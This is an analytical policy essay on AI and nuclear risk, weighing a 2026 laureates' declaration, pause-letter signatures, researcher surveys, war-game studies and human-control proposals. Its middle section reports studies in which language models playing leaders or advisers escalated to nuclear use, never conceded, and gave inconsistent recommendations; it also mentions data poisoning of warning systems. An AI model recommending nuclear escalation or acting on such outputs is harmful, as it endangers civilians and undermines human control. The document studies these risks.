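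Peace organisations have interests too. IPPNW exists to oppose nuclear war. Soka Gakkai, a Japanese Buddhist organisation, has long campaigned against nuclear weapons, and its *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on AI and Nuclear War* (2026) lists it as one of 12 bodies that supported the event. Such groups' support for abolishing nuclear weapons is sincere, but it is not very informative because it is expected. Readers would learn more from the signature of a retired commander of nuclear forces. Some press coverage needs the same caution. IPS's *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (2026) gives a full account of the speeches, but a note at the end discloses that IPS produced it in collaboration with Soka Gakkai International.

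Free Times names 20 of the universities and institutes that sent people. Seven are American and one, Tsinghua, is Chinese. None are from Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, five of the nine nuclear-armed states. The list is incomplete, and people from those countries may have attended in some other capacity, so this is only weak evidence that they were unrepresented. Russell had the same difficulty in 1955, when no Soviet scientist signed. Missing signatures matter more for a text that asks for treaties than for one that only warns. A Russian official can dismiss an appeal without Russian names as a Western one. Scientists from outside the West do sign in some fields, and Chinese scientists have signed several joint statements with Western colleagues on the risks of frontier AI.

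### The 2023 pause letter and its false names

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 asked laboratories for a voluntary six-month halt, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop promptly. The signers also wanted new regulators, liability for harm that AI causes and more public money for safety research, according to Fortune (2023). Over 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

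Some of the signatures on the letter were fake. Pirate Wires reported that the list journalists saw before publication had Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Bill Gates at the top, and also included the rapper Ja Rule. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, which relays reporting by the *Guardian*, adds President Xi Jinping of China and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. The letter had about 1,800 signatures by then. LeCun had to say publicly that he disagreed with it.

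A few false names among 1,800 barely change the total, but Altman's and Xi's did damage because they suggested support where the letter most needed it and lacked it. Altman seemed to be asking his own company to stop. Anyone who believed Xi had signed had an answer to the most common objection to a pause, that China would carry on.

Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the institute, told Pirate Wires that the Altman and Gates signatures were fake. He said the institute removed them and tightened its vetting as soon as it learned of them. This was the right fix, but journalists had already received the list. Emailing each prominent signer first would probably have delayed publication by a day or two at most. Organisers of an employees' letter can also check names against work email addresses.

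The laureates signed on paper at a public ceremony in Rome, so forgery is a concern mainly for signatures submitted through a website. Before quoting a total from the Rome Declaration's online page, a reader should find out how the organisers confirm names and whether they publish corrections.

### Why people signed

Even genuine signatures can mislead readers about what the signers believe. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, interviewed experts who had signed the pause letter early. Most did not expect the laboratories to pause. The letter's language brought human extinction to mind, but many of the experts worried more about how fast companies were competing to release products. They signed mainly to slow that race or to start a public argument about it.

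This was a course paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was not peer reviewed, and people who agree to an interview may differ from those who don't. The interviewees also read and approved how the paper represented them, which makes misquotation unlikely but gave them a chance to tidy up their reasons afterwards. Even so, the finding is plausible, and it suggests that a signature on an open letter shows only that the signer prefers the letter to exist with their name on it. The signer may not think its main request is feasible or even wise.

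Being cited in a letter is even weaker evidence of support for it than signing it. Asia Business Daily reported that some researchers whose papers the pause letter cited as evidence of danger criticised the letter as an overstatement.

### Whether signers speak for their field

A letter attracts people who agree with it, and nobody records how many read it and decided not to sign. So 1,800 signatures can't show what most AI researchers think. A survey can give a better estimate because it starts from a defined group and reports how many of them answered.

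Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019 and published the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They contacted people with papers at two leading conferences, and 524 responded, or about 17%. Some questions were about colleagues in the respondent's own country who did military or intelligence work for it. Each respondent saw two of three kinds of work: lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and software to plan the military's storage and transport.

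A large majority opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons. Opposition to the other two uses, especially the logistics software, was weaker. The signers of the 2015 letter therefore seem to have been fairly typical of their field on autonomous weapons, but the result doesn't apply to military AI in general. It also doesn't show support for a treaty, because a researcher can refuse to build a weapon, or want colleagues to refuse, and still doubt that a ban would work. The three uses did not include nuclear command and control, which is the main military concern in the Rome Declaration.

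In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey that covered the risks of AI more broadly, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. About 15% of those contacted responded, giving 2,778 responses from people who had published at any of six leading venues. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Respondents disagreed about how fast AI should progress. About a third said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future, and slightly more chose faster progress.

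These answers show that many others in the field shared the pause letter signers' concern about catastrophe, but the letter's call for a slowdown did not represent the field's view.

The surveys had response rates of 15% and 17%, so any of these results could change if the people who did not answer held very different views. Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about its dangers, which would inflate the figures for risk. That bias could hardly account for a large majority against autonomous weapons, but it could easily reverse a near-even split on speed. The surveys are also too old to show what researchers think of the AI systems of 2026.

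*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) is more recent, but it surveys the general public in nine countries rather than researchers. Its design would be worth copying in a new survey of the field. It measures whether people find lethal autonomy morally unacceptable separately from whether they support military AI, then examines how the two attitudes are related. Asking researchers both kinds of question could show whether those who object to "killer robots" also object to software that only advises an officer.

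### What a Nobel prize adds

A prize in physics or peace does not make anyone an authority on AI or nuclear strategy. For example, at Lindau in July 2026 the physics laureate David Gross estimated the chance of nuclear war at about 2% a year and concluded that the "half-life" of civilisation is 34 years. The mathematics is right. If the chance is the same every year, the probability of getting through *n* years without a nuclear war is 0.98 to the power *n*, which falls to one half after about 34 years. But the 2% is a judgement about politics and military systems, and particle physics does not help to make it. Gross thinks the figure was half as high at the end of the twentieth century. At 1% a year the half-life would be 69 years.

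Gross also told the 600 young scientists there that he was concerned about how little young physicists knew about nuclear weapons. He urged them to inform themselves and then to use "the authority you have as excellent scientists" with friends, family and colleagues. Informing themselves is what justifies using that authority, because being an excellent physicist doesn't guarantee knowledge of nuclear weapons. Other laureates have been open about the limits of their position. More than 100 of them appealed for peace in Ukraine in March 2022 and acknowledged, in the text in Mainstream Weekly's *Declaration 2022* (2022), that as scientists they have "no political mandate".

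The name of the prize can also hide relevant expertise. Geoffrey Hinton won the physics prize in 2024 for work on neural networks, the technology behind current AI, and he knows far more about it than most physicists do. Looking up what a signer has worked on is more reliable than going by the prize.

Defenders of these assemblies reply that laureates attract attention to content that specialists supply. The Chicago organisers described the laureates as "a stand-in for the world's collective conscience", who would meet with experts in the field. Religion Watch quotes Brian Schmidt as saying that he might reach a million people, while the Pope can reach two billion. This argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but reach has no bearing on whether a statement is right. The actress Sharon Stone, who attended the signing in Rome, might add more reach than most of the laureates.

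So the strength of the reply depends on how much the specialists contributed. The Chicago organising committee included Scott Sagan of Stanford, Francesca Giovannini of Harvard's Managing the Atom project and Alexandra Bell of the *Bulletin*, all of whom work on nuclear policy, and 44 nuclear experts signed the text. None of the committee's listed posts was at an AI laboratory or in AI research, which may be why the text covers treaties in detail but has only one paragraph on AI. AI specialists took part in Rome, but without the names of the drafters or a full list of signers, an outsider can't tell whether those specialists wrote the clauses on AI or agreed with them.

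A laureate's name is a fair reason to read a declaration, but the declaration's factual claims need separate evidence. For example, W. E. Moerner, a chemistry laureate, said at Lindau that AI models in simulated war games had almost invariably escalated towards nuclear use. Whether that result is worrying depends on how the researchers set up the games.

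## Testing the claim that AI makes nuclear war more likely

The war games that Moerner mentioned are relevant to only one of the ways AI might lead to nuclear war. Declarations tend to treat these ways as one, but each needs its own evidence, since a language model's behaviour in a game is not evidence of whether a satellite can find a missile truck. There are six main ways. Leaders could have less time to decide. A warning could be false, or an enemy could manipulate it. Officers could trust a machine's advice too much. A cyberattack could reach a command system. Better tracking of submarines and mobile missiles could make a state doubt that it could retaliate. And governments could lose the shared facts they need to settle a crisis.

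All the evidence on whether AI makes nuclear war more likely is indirect. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, notes that governments classify most information about their nuclear command systems, and that these systems differ from state to state. Outsiders therefore cannot count near misses before and after a state adopted AI, and have to rely on history, experiments with people, games played by language models, and reasoning from deterrence theory. This evidence makes it fairly likely that some uses of AI would raise the chance of a mistake, but it does not show that AI has raised the overall risk of nuclear war so far.

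### Time, false warning and the night of 26 September 1983

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine can take much less. AI doesn't change these flight times, but it could change how much time leaders have to decide how to respond. They could have more time if software sifts sensor data faster than analysts can, or less if the armed forces use the extra speed to act sooner.

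In conventional war, the United States has used the speed of AI to act sooner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports from the war against Iran that the Maven Smart System, American targeting software, brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped American forces strike thousands of targets in a short time. This is evidence of how one military used the time it saved, but it is limited evidence about nuclear decisions, because an attacker working through a list of targets wants to go fast, whereas a leader who doubts a warning has good reason to wait.

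The worry about false warnings comes from a known weakness of modern AI. Early-warning systems have used some automation since the Cold War, but the older software followed fixed rules. Newer models learn patterns from data, and Saltini notes that they can confidently identify things that are not there. In a warning system, such a model might report a missile that does not exist or miss one that does. Kimball told the assembly at Castel Gandolfo that an enemy could also cause errors by corrupting the data (data poisoning). No public test shows how often either kind of error would happen in a working nuclear warning system, so people usually turn to history, especially the events of one night in 1983.

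On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computers indicated that the United States had launched one intercontinental missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the satellite warnings.

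This case shows that a warning system can report a wrong result with high confidence, in a way its designers did not foresee, and that a person can catch the error. Here the person used some knowledge of strategy that the computers lacked and information that did not depend on the satellites.

The Petrov incident doesn't show that he alone prevented a war. Had he reported an attack, his report would have gone to senior officers and then to political leaders, who might also have waited for radar confirmation. A single case also can't show how often such errors occur, and we can only study the ones that ended well. The Soviet software was not AI in the modern sense, and a system that learned from data might have handled the sunlight better but failed on something else.

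People can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The case is a counterexample to the argument, based on Petrov, that humans should overrule computers.

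### Why most alarms would be false

Petrov's doubts also made statistical sense. Suppose, for illustration, that a real attack happens once in a century and that a warning system makes one judgement a day. The system catches 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one in every 1,000 days without an attack. A century has about 36,500 days, so the system will produce about 37 false alarms and probably one true alarm. An officer who sees an alarm and knows nothing else should put the chance of a real attack at about 1 in 38, or just under 3%, even though the system is right on 99.9% of days.

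The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | False alarms per century | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One system, with a false alarm on 1 quiet day in 1,000 | About 37 | 3% |
| A better system, with a false alarm on 1 quiet day in 10,000 | About 4 | 21% |
| Two independent systems of the original kind, which must both raise the alarm | About 0.04 | 96% |
| The original system, on a crisis day when the chance of an attack is already 1 in 100 | (A single day) | 91% |

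Suppose AI produced the better system in the second row, with a tenth as many false alarms. About four alarms in five would still be false. Adding a second system helps far more, but only if its errors are independent of the first system's. If one AI model combines the satellite and radar data into a single estimate, one error in the model can corrupt both, and the officer no longer has an independent check.

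The last row limits the argument. In peacetime, an officer should treat a lone alarm as probably false. In a severe crisis, leaders may reasonably think an attack quite likely before any alarm sounds, which makes an alarm from the same system much more credible. So a false alarm is most dangerous in a crisis, when leaders have the least statistical reason to doubt it.

### Do people trust the machine too much?

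With the better system, an officer would see a false alarm about once in 27 years, instead of once in less than three. That is an improvement, but people may stop questioning a system that is almost never wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made significantly more errors of over-reliance when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a tenfold cut in false alarms also made officers ten times more likely to believe each one, they would believe as many false alarms as before. Nobody has measured whether the effect is close to that large.

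Automation bias is over-reliance on automated advice. It can lead people to act on a false alert, or to do nothing because no alert came. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because a machine gave it.

Two related experiments test both in a military setting. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Most participants then received a suggestion, which was sometimes wrong, from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, described as highly confident or not, while a control group received none. They found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew the most.

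In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared these cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier sample. Each person identified a target, received advice, and could then change their answer, so the researchers could see who gave in to bad advice and who ignored good advice. The cadets did better than the public, and their trust more closely matched the quality of the advice. The researchers think military training and lessons about AI probably explain this, but acknowledge that their design cannot prove it.

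This is mildly good news, and it counts against the simple claim that soldiers will do whatever the computer suggests. But the cadets were volunteers answering a survey of about 12 minutes for a tiny bonus on their course mark, and they had no reason to fear that their families would be dead within half an hour. The final decision on nuclear use also often belongs to a president or prime minister, who may have had no such training. The results from the public are perhaps a better guide to how those leaders would behave, and in that group the people who knew a little about AI were the ones who relied on it too much.

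### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight fictional nations, all controlled by the same model, chose among 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear strikes, over 14 simulated days. The researchers tested five models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and an unrefined version of GPT-4), starting from a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Later researchers have built on this study from the period just after ChatGPT appeared, but it is now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced those models several times.

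Moerner's "almost invariably" better describes the results of a more recent study. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action from a ladder of 30 options, and the action didn't have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something or surrendering.

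The rules of Payne's game help explain these alarming numbers. The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gains enough territory wins. Nuclear combat wears down both sides' forces, but territory decides the winner, however many people have died. A model that plays to win will therefore tend to escalate. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower, though already extreme, step, and a rule meant to simulate accidents raised it to all-out war.

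Payne's finding about deadlines is more useful. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference, and Payne says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. But real nuclear crises have deadlines, and a model that looked restrained in a test without one might not stay restrained in a real crisis.

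*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reduced the problem to a single move. The model advises a nuclear-armed country against an opponent that has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate. Launching always wins, and the prompt never mentions civilians or ethics. Touchent tested nine models in three situations and four languages, with 30 runs of each combination. Launch rates ranged from 0 to 100%. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and never in Japanese. Adding one sentence telling it to reason only in English raised the 40% to 93%, so the launch rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

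The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found instead that models rarely recommend using nuclear weapons. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision systems for the US government. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

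GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies. It launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's game, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games for Payne, and recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers for Jensen and colleagues. The figures are not strictly comparable, because each of Payne's games offers many chances to use a weapon, while each question from Jensen and colleagues offers only one. But the gap is so wide that the set-up must account for much of it, so a claim such as "AI chose nuclear war in 95% of games" needs to come with a description of the game.

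Very little of this applies to early warning in real command systems, because the models in these games received written descriptions of events and did not have to interpret satellite or radar signals. No nuclear-armed state proposes to let a language model take the leader's role, either. A model is more likely to serve as an adviser that summarises intelligence or drafts a list of options, and the most relevant result for that use is about consistency. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the possible answers in a different order each time. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would see a firm recommendation and not know that asking again might produce a different one.

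The answers also varied with the country being advised. Averaged over all eight models, 31% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues rightly decline to call this bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser would account for them. They have no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether experts would have threatened less or agreed more often. A military would also add its own instructions and documents to a model, which could make it behave better or worse than the versions tested.

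### Cyberattack, tracking and forged information

The other three paths rest mostly on argument. Kimball warned that AI would give attackers more ways into a nuclear command system, and Saltini adds that AI can be tampered with in ways that older software can't. Both claims are plausible, but we can't infer from them how likely a successful attack is. Kimball gave no example of a successful attack on such a system.

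American leaders might also mistake an attack on conventional forces for an attack on nuclear ones. The Pentagon plans to link its conventional and nuclear command systems more closely. If an enemy broke into software that serves both, intending only to disrupt conventional forces, American leaders might think it was trying to disable their nuclear weapons. This argument depends on how the systems connect, and AI makes the problem worse mainly by giving states a reason to link them.

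Using AI to track missiles could raise the risk of nuclear war even if no state put AI into its nuclear command system. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to strike back, so states hide missiles in submarines and on trucks. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argue that AI could improve both the tracking of mobile launchers and the guidance of conventional long-range missiles. A state that feared losing its launchers might then be tempted to use them early in a crisis. Kimball mentions building more weapons as a slower response.

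The theory behind this is old and widely accepted, but Su and colleagues describe a possibility, not something that has happened. The size of the effect is also uncertain. If a country has 100 mobile missiles and its enemy can find and destroy 90, the remaining ten could still destroy ten cities, which ought to deter almost anyone. But the missiles' owner doesn't know whether the enemy can find 50 or 99, and may assume the worst. So fear of better tracking could do harm before the tracking works well. A promise to keep humans in charge of launch decisions would not help, because the humans would be the ones deciding to launch early.

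The evidence is weakest on the loss of shared facts. The specialists at Pugwash's July workshop listed uses of AI that "undermine information integrity" among the most worrying. These could include forging a recording of a president ordering an attack, or faking a satellite image of missiles leaving their base. Governments have their own sensors and intelligence services, so a forgery would probably not fool them for long. It seems more dangerous if it leads the public to pressure a leader who privately suspects that it is fake, or if it appears in a crisis too short for anyone to check.

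### The case that AI could make deterrence safer

Saltini stresses the risks but also describes benefits. AI could vet possible missile launches faster before officers alert political leaders, spot preparations for a launch in satellite images, and perhaps distinguish one type of attack from another. She thinks it helps most in narrow tasks where other systems and people check its results. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using the Maven system needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If warning centres saved similar amounts of labour, their analysts could spend more time on the few signals that are hard to interpret.

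In October 2024 the head of US nuclear forces said, in a statement quoted by Kimball, that AI and data analytics "improve our deterrence posture". The reasoning is that deterrence needs an enemy to expect retaliation, and tools that help a state detect an attack and stay in contact with its forces make retaliation more certain. A state confident that it can strike back after an attack also has less need to fire on warning. Some experiments suggest that a threat can be more credible when it relies on automation, because the enemy cannot hope that a human will lose their nerve. Payne, who cites that work, finds the implications troubling, with good reason, because automated retaliation that nobody can stop would also go ahead after a false alarm.

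Nuclear forces have used automation for decades without a nuclear war. This is some evidence that deterrence can tolerate automation, but it comes from older, rule-based systems whose workings engineers could inspect. According to VCDNP's *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* (2024), all four panellists at a discussion in Vienna that year said that the five main nuclear powers regard full automation of nuclear command as inconceivable. French think-tank experts opposed any use of AI in France's command system, while their Chinese counterparts accepted it in a supporting role.

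The main reply to the claim that AI gives leaders more time, offered at Pugwash's workshop, is that people may use that time to check the AI's output. Suppose that software cuts the analysis of a signal from six minutes to one, but officers need five minutes to confirm the result. The leader gains five minutes only if the officers skip the check, and then the decision rests on an unconfirmed assessment. According to Saltini, the most capable models are generally also the hardest to interpret, which makes this problem worse. The reply is weaker where checking is quick. A program that points to one truck in a satellite photograph saves hours of searching, and an analyst can check the result in seconds.

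AI could also help with arms control. Pugwash's specialists thought it could detect possible nuclear tests, analyse satellite images and support inspectors where a state restricts their access. But a program that counts mobile missiles for a treaty can also find them for an attack. The two sides can agree in a treaty on what each may see and when, but without one, the side being watched has good reason to hide its missiles, which makes its rivals harder to reassure.

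## Turning the nuclear demands into measures states can carry out

A government that accepted the Rome Declaration's demands on AI and nuclear forces could start on some of them alone, by reviewing its own safeguards or taking missiles off high alert. A treaty would require other states to agree, and a promise not to attack command systems has little effect unless other states believe it. The main obstacle is that states cannot see the software in each other's command systems and do not want to reveal their own.

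### A human decision on launch

Most nuclear-armed states already accept this demand in some form. In a statement that Kimball collected, from its report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. So it did not abandon the principle when it cut similar words from its 2023 declaration on military AI. Su and colleagues report that American officials had consulted allies, who suggested the subject needed much more discussion.

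Pakistan joined France, the United Kingdom and the United States in endorsing the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding text from a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. The text repeats the promise those three countries made in 2022. In October 2026 an Indian member of parliament told a UN committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Neither Kimball nor Su and colleagues record a comparable statement by Israel or North Korea.

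The same governments are much less willing to let others set the terms. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. It demands human control and oversight over the whole command system, while the Rome sentence covers only the final decision. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines that put human control into practice, and to voluntarily tell other states how they do it.

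The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine votes against came from nuclear-armed states. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, reports that all nuclear weapons states either opposed the resolution or abstained. This implies that China abstained, and probably India and Pakistan as well.

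| State | Public position on AI and nuclear use | Vote on the 2025 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" in all cases (2026) | Against |
| Russia | Human judgement plays a "decisive role" (2026) | Against |
| United Kingdom | Human control and involvement in all critical actions (2022) | Against |
| France | The same (2022) | Against |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Abstained |
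| India | Humans should take the decision (2026) | Probably abstained |
| Pakistan | Endorsed the Seoul text (2024) | Probably abstained |
| Israel | None that Kimball or Su and colleagues record | Against |
| North Korea | None that Kimball or Su and colleagues record | Against |

When the American delegation opposed a broader resolution on military AI, it said it feared "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Britain and France voted against only the nuclear resolution. Its preamble takes note of their own policy, so they are unlikely to have objected to the principle. More likely, they did not want states without nuclear weapons to tell them how to run their forces. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank ORF, finds that rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide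 between nuclear and non-nuclear states limit what the resolution can do.

The same divide was visible a year later. At a UN conference in December 2026, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*).

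A government that wanted to go beyond a general promise could publish a list of what software may do between the first sensor reading and the launch, and define the human role in law. The US Congress did some of this in 2024, when it passed legislation making it US policy that AI must not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. Outsiders can check whether such a law or doctrine exists and notice if it changes, but they can't check whether the actual systems follow it.

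This kind of promise has a precedent. In 1994 the American and Russian presidents agreed to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could verify this, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The agreement improved relations a little and probably did nothing for safety in a crisis. A promise about AI could do slightly more, because engineers and officers could cite it when asked to build or accept something that would break it.

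### What the United States and China affirmed in 2024

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Each government published its own account of the meeting, but they produced no joint treaty or technical annex. The statement mattered mostly because it put China's position on record after the United States had publicly asked China and Russia for such a commitment.

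The two presidents did not say what a person must know or do to be in control, whether an order given in advance would count, or whether the principle applied to software that issues warnings and selects targets. They also gave no way to check whether the commitment was being kept. Nikita Gryazin, a fellow at the European Leadership Network, a security research group in London, calls the statement an encouraging precedent but notes that it did not define how the commitment should work in practice. According to Kimball, the major nuclear powers had still not held sustained talks on that question by July 2026.

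Xi and President Donald Trump discussed AI again at their Washington summit in September 2026 but reached no formal agreement on it, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*. The two governments again gave different accounts. China said that "AI must be kept under human control", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), while the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

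In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had started. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models and of keeping human judgement in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed, at a meeting in China, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The reported agreement would cover all military decisions, not only nuclear ones, but "involved" is weaker than "control", because it could describe an officer who only glances at a screen and presses a button.

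War on the Rocks points out that none of these arrangements includes enforcement or verification, and it judges them as confidence-building measures instead of arms control. By that standard they are worth having. The dialogue could usefully begin with each side explaining what it means by human control, since the term may describe quite different procedures in Washington and Beijing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. Liao also said that researchers still lack concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or widens a war, a criticism that applies to the Rome text too.

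### When an AI warning reaches a leader

Here is one such scenario, with invented details. At three in the morning, a program combines satellite and radar data and calculates a 94% chance that an adversary has launched six missiles. An officer telephones the president, who has about ten minutes to decide, and reads out this estimate and three possible responses ranked by a second program.

The president will make the final decision, which satisfies the Rome sentence. But the Pugwash workshop of July 2026 found that having a person "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful control. The first six conditions below combine Pugwash's requirements with Gryazin's. The seventh follows from Gryazin's and Kimball's demand that people be able to stop an automated process.

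| Condition | How it could fail that night | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The president knows that AI produced the assessment | The officer says "our sensors confirm a launch", because the label got lost on the way up | A rule that every report states its origin, at every level |
| Someone on the call understands the system | A contractor updated the model last week, and nobody on duty knows what changed | Training, and no updates without notice to the operators |
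| They can challenge its assumptions and its confidence | Nobody can say what the 94% rests on or what would lower it | Software that shows the underlying data and known weaknesses |
| They have an independent assessment | The "separate" radar report has passed through the same program | At least one sensor that people read without the program |
| They have time to use it | The missiles come from a nearby submarine, or the president takes six minutes to reach | A force that does not have to launch before the missiles land |
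| The president has the authority to reject the assessment, and feels free to | Advisers treat any figure above 90% as confirmation and fear blame for ignoring it | A written rule that no score obliges anyone to act |
| Rejection takes effect | Other linked systems have already begun to prepare an attack | A physical interlock that blocks the next step until a person acts |

The independent assessment probably matters most. A president who has an extra ten minutes but no such assessment can only wait, and has no better grounds for rejecting the number at the end. Even a short delay may be enough when there is an independent assessment, as it was for Petrov. Kimball quotes a warning from Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, that using AI to merge many sources into a single picture "may create false confidence" among leaders.

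The sixth condition is the hardest to confirm from a rule book, but a state could test it by slipping false assessments into exercises and counting how often the staff catch them. The exercises should also include true assessments that look odd, because the crew of the Vincennes made the opposite mistake. Even if all seven conditions were met and the decision was a human one, it could still be wrong.

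### A treaty on AI in command systems

To negotiate the treaty that the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly wants, states would first have to replace "reckless integration" with specific rules that engineers either follow or don't. Kimball suggests some. States would keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from the authority to launch. They would not use AI to choose targets for nuclear war plans or new targets during a nuclear war. They would also build in "firebreaks", automatic stops that prevent escalation until a human approves it.

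More such proposals may come from a joint project that the Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks* describes. The association is working with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network to develop specific options for AI safety in nuclear operations, responding to a call from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Kimball and Gryazin work for two of the project's three partners, so their agreement does not amount to two independent judgements.

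Verification is the largest technical problem. Inspectors can count missiles because missiles are big, take a long time to build and stay the same between visits. Software has none of these properties, and operators could replace a version the day after an inspector approved it. A thorough inspection would also reveal the weak points of the most secret system a state owns. Su and colleagues note that inspectors have mainly monitored non-proliferation through physical activity and tangible evidence, which suits AI badly. They add that the NPT limits what nuclear-armed states may share with others about their weapons.

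Physical separation is a partial exception. Inspectors could in principle confirm, without reading any code, that no cable connects a warning computer to a launch network, but only for the day of their visit. Su and colleagues also suggest the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification as a possible model for building confidence where states cannot share information. The United States launched the partnership in 2014, and it brings together 30 countries and the European Union. Kimball's less ambitious proposal is for nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts on where they use AI in command systems and how they limit the risks. This would provide transparency without verification, though false reports would carry some risk of exposure.

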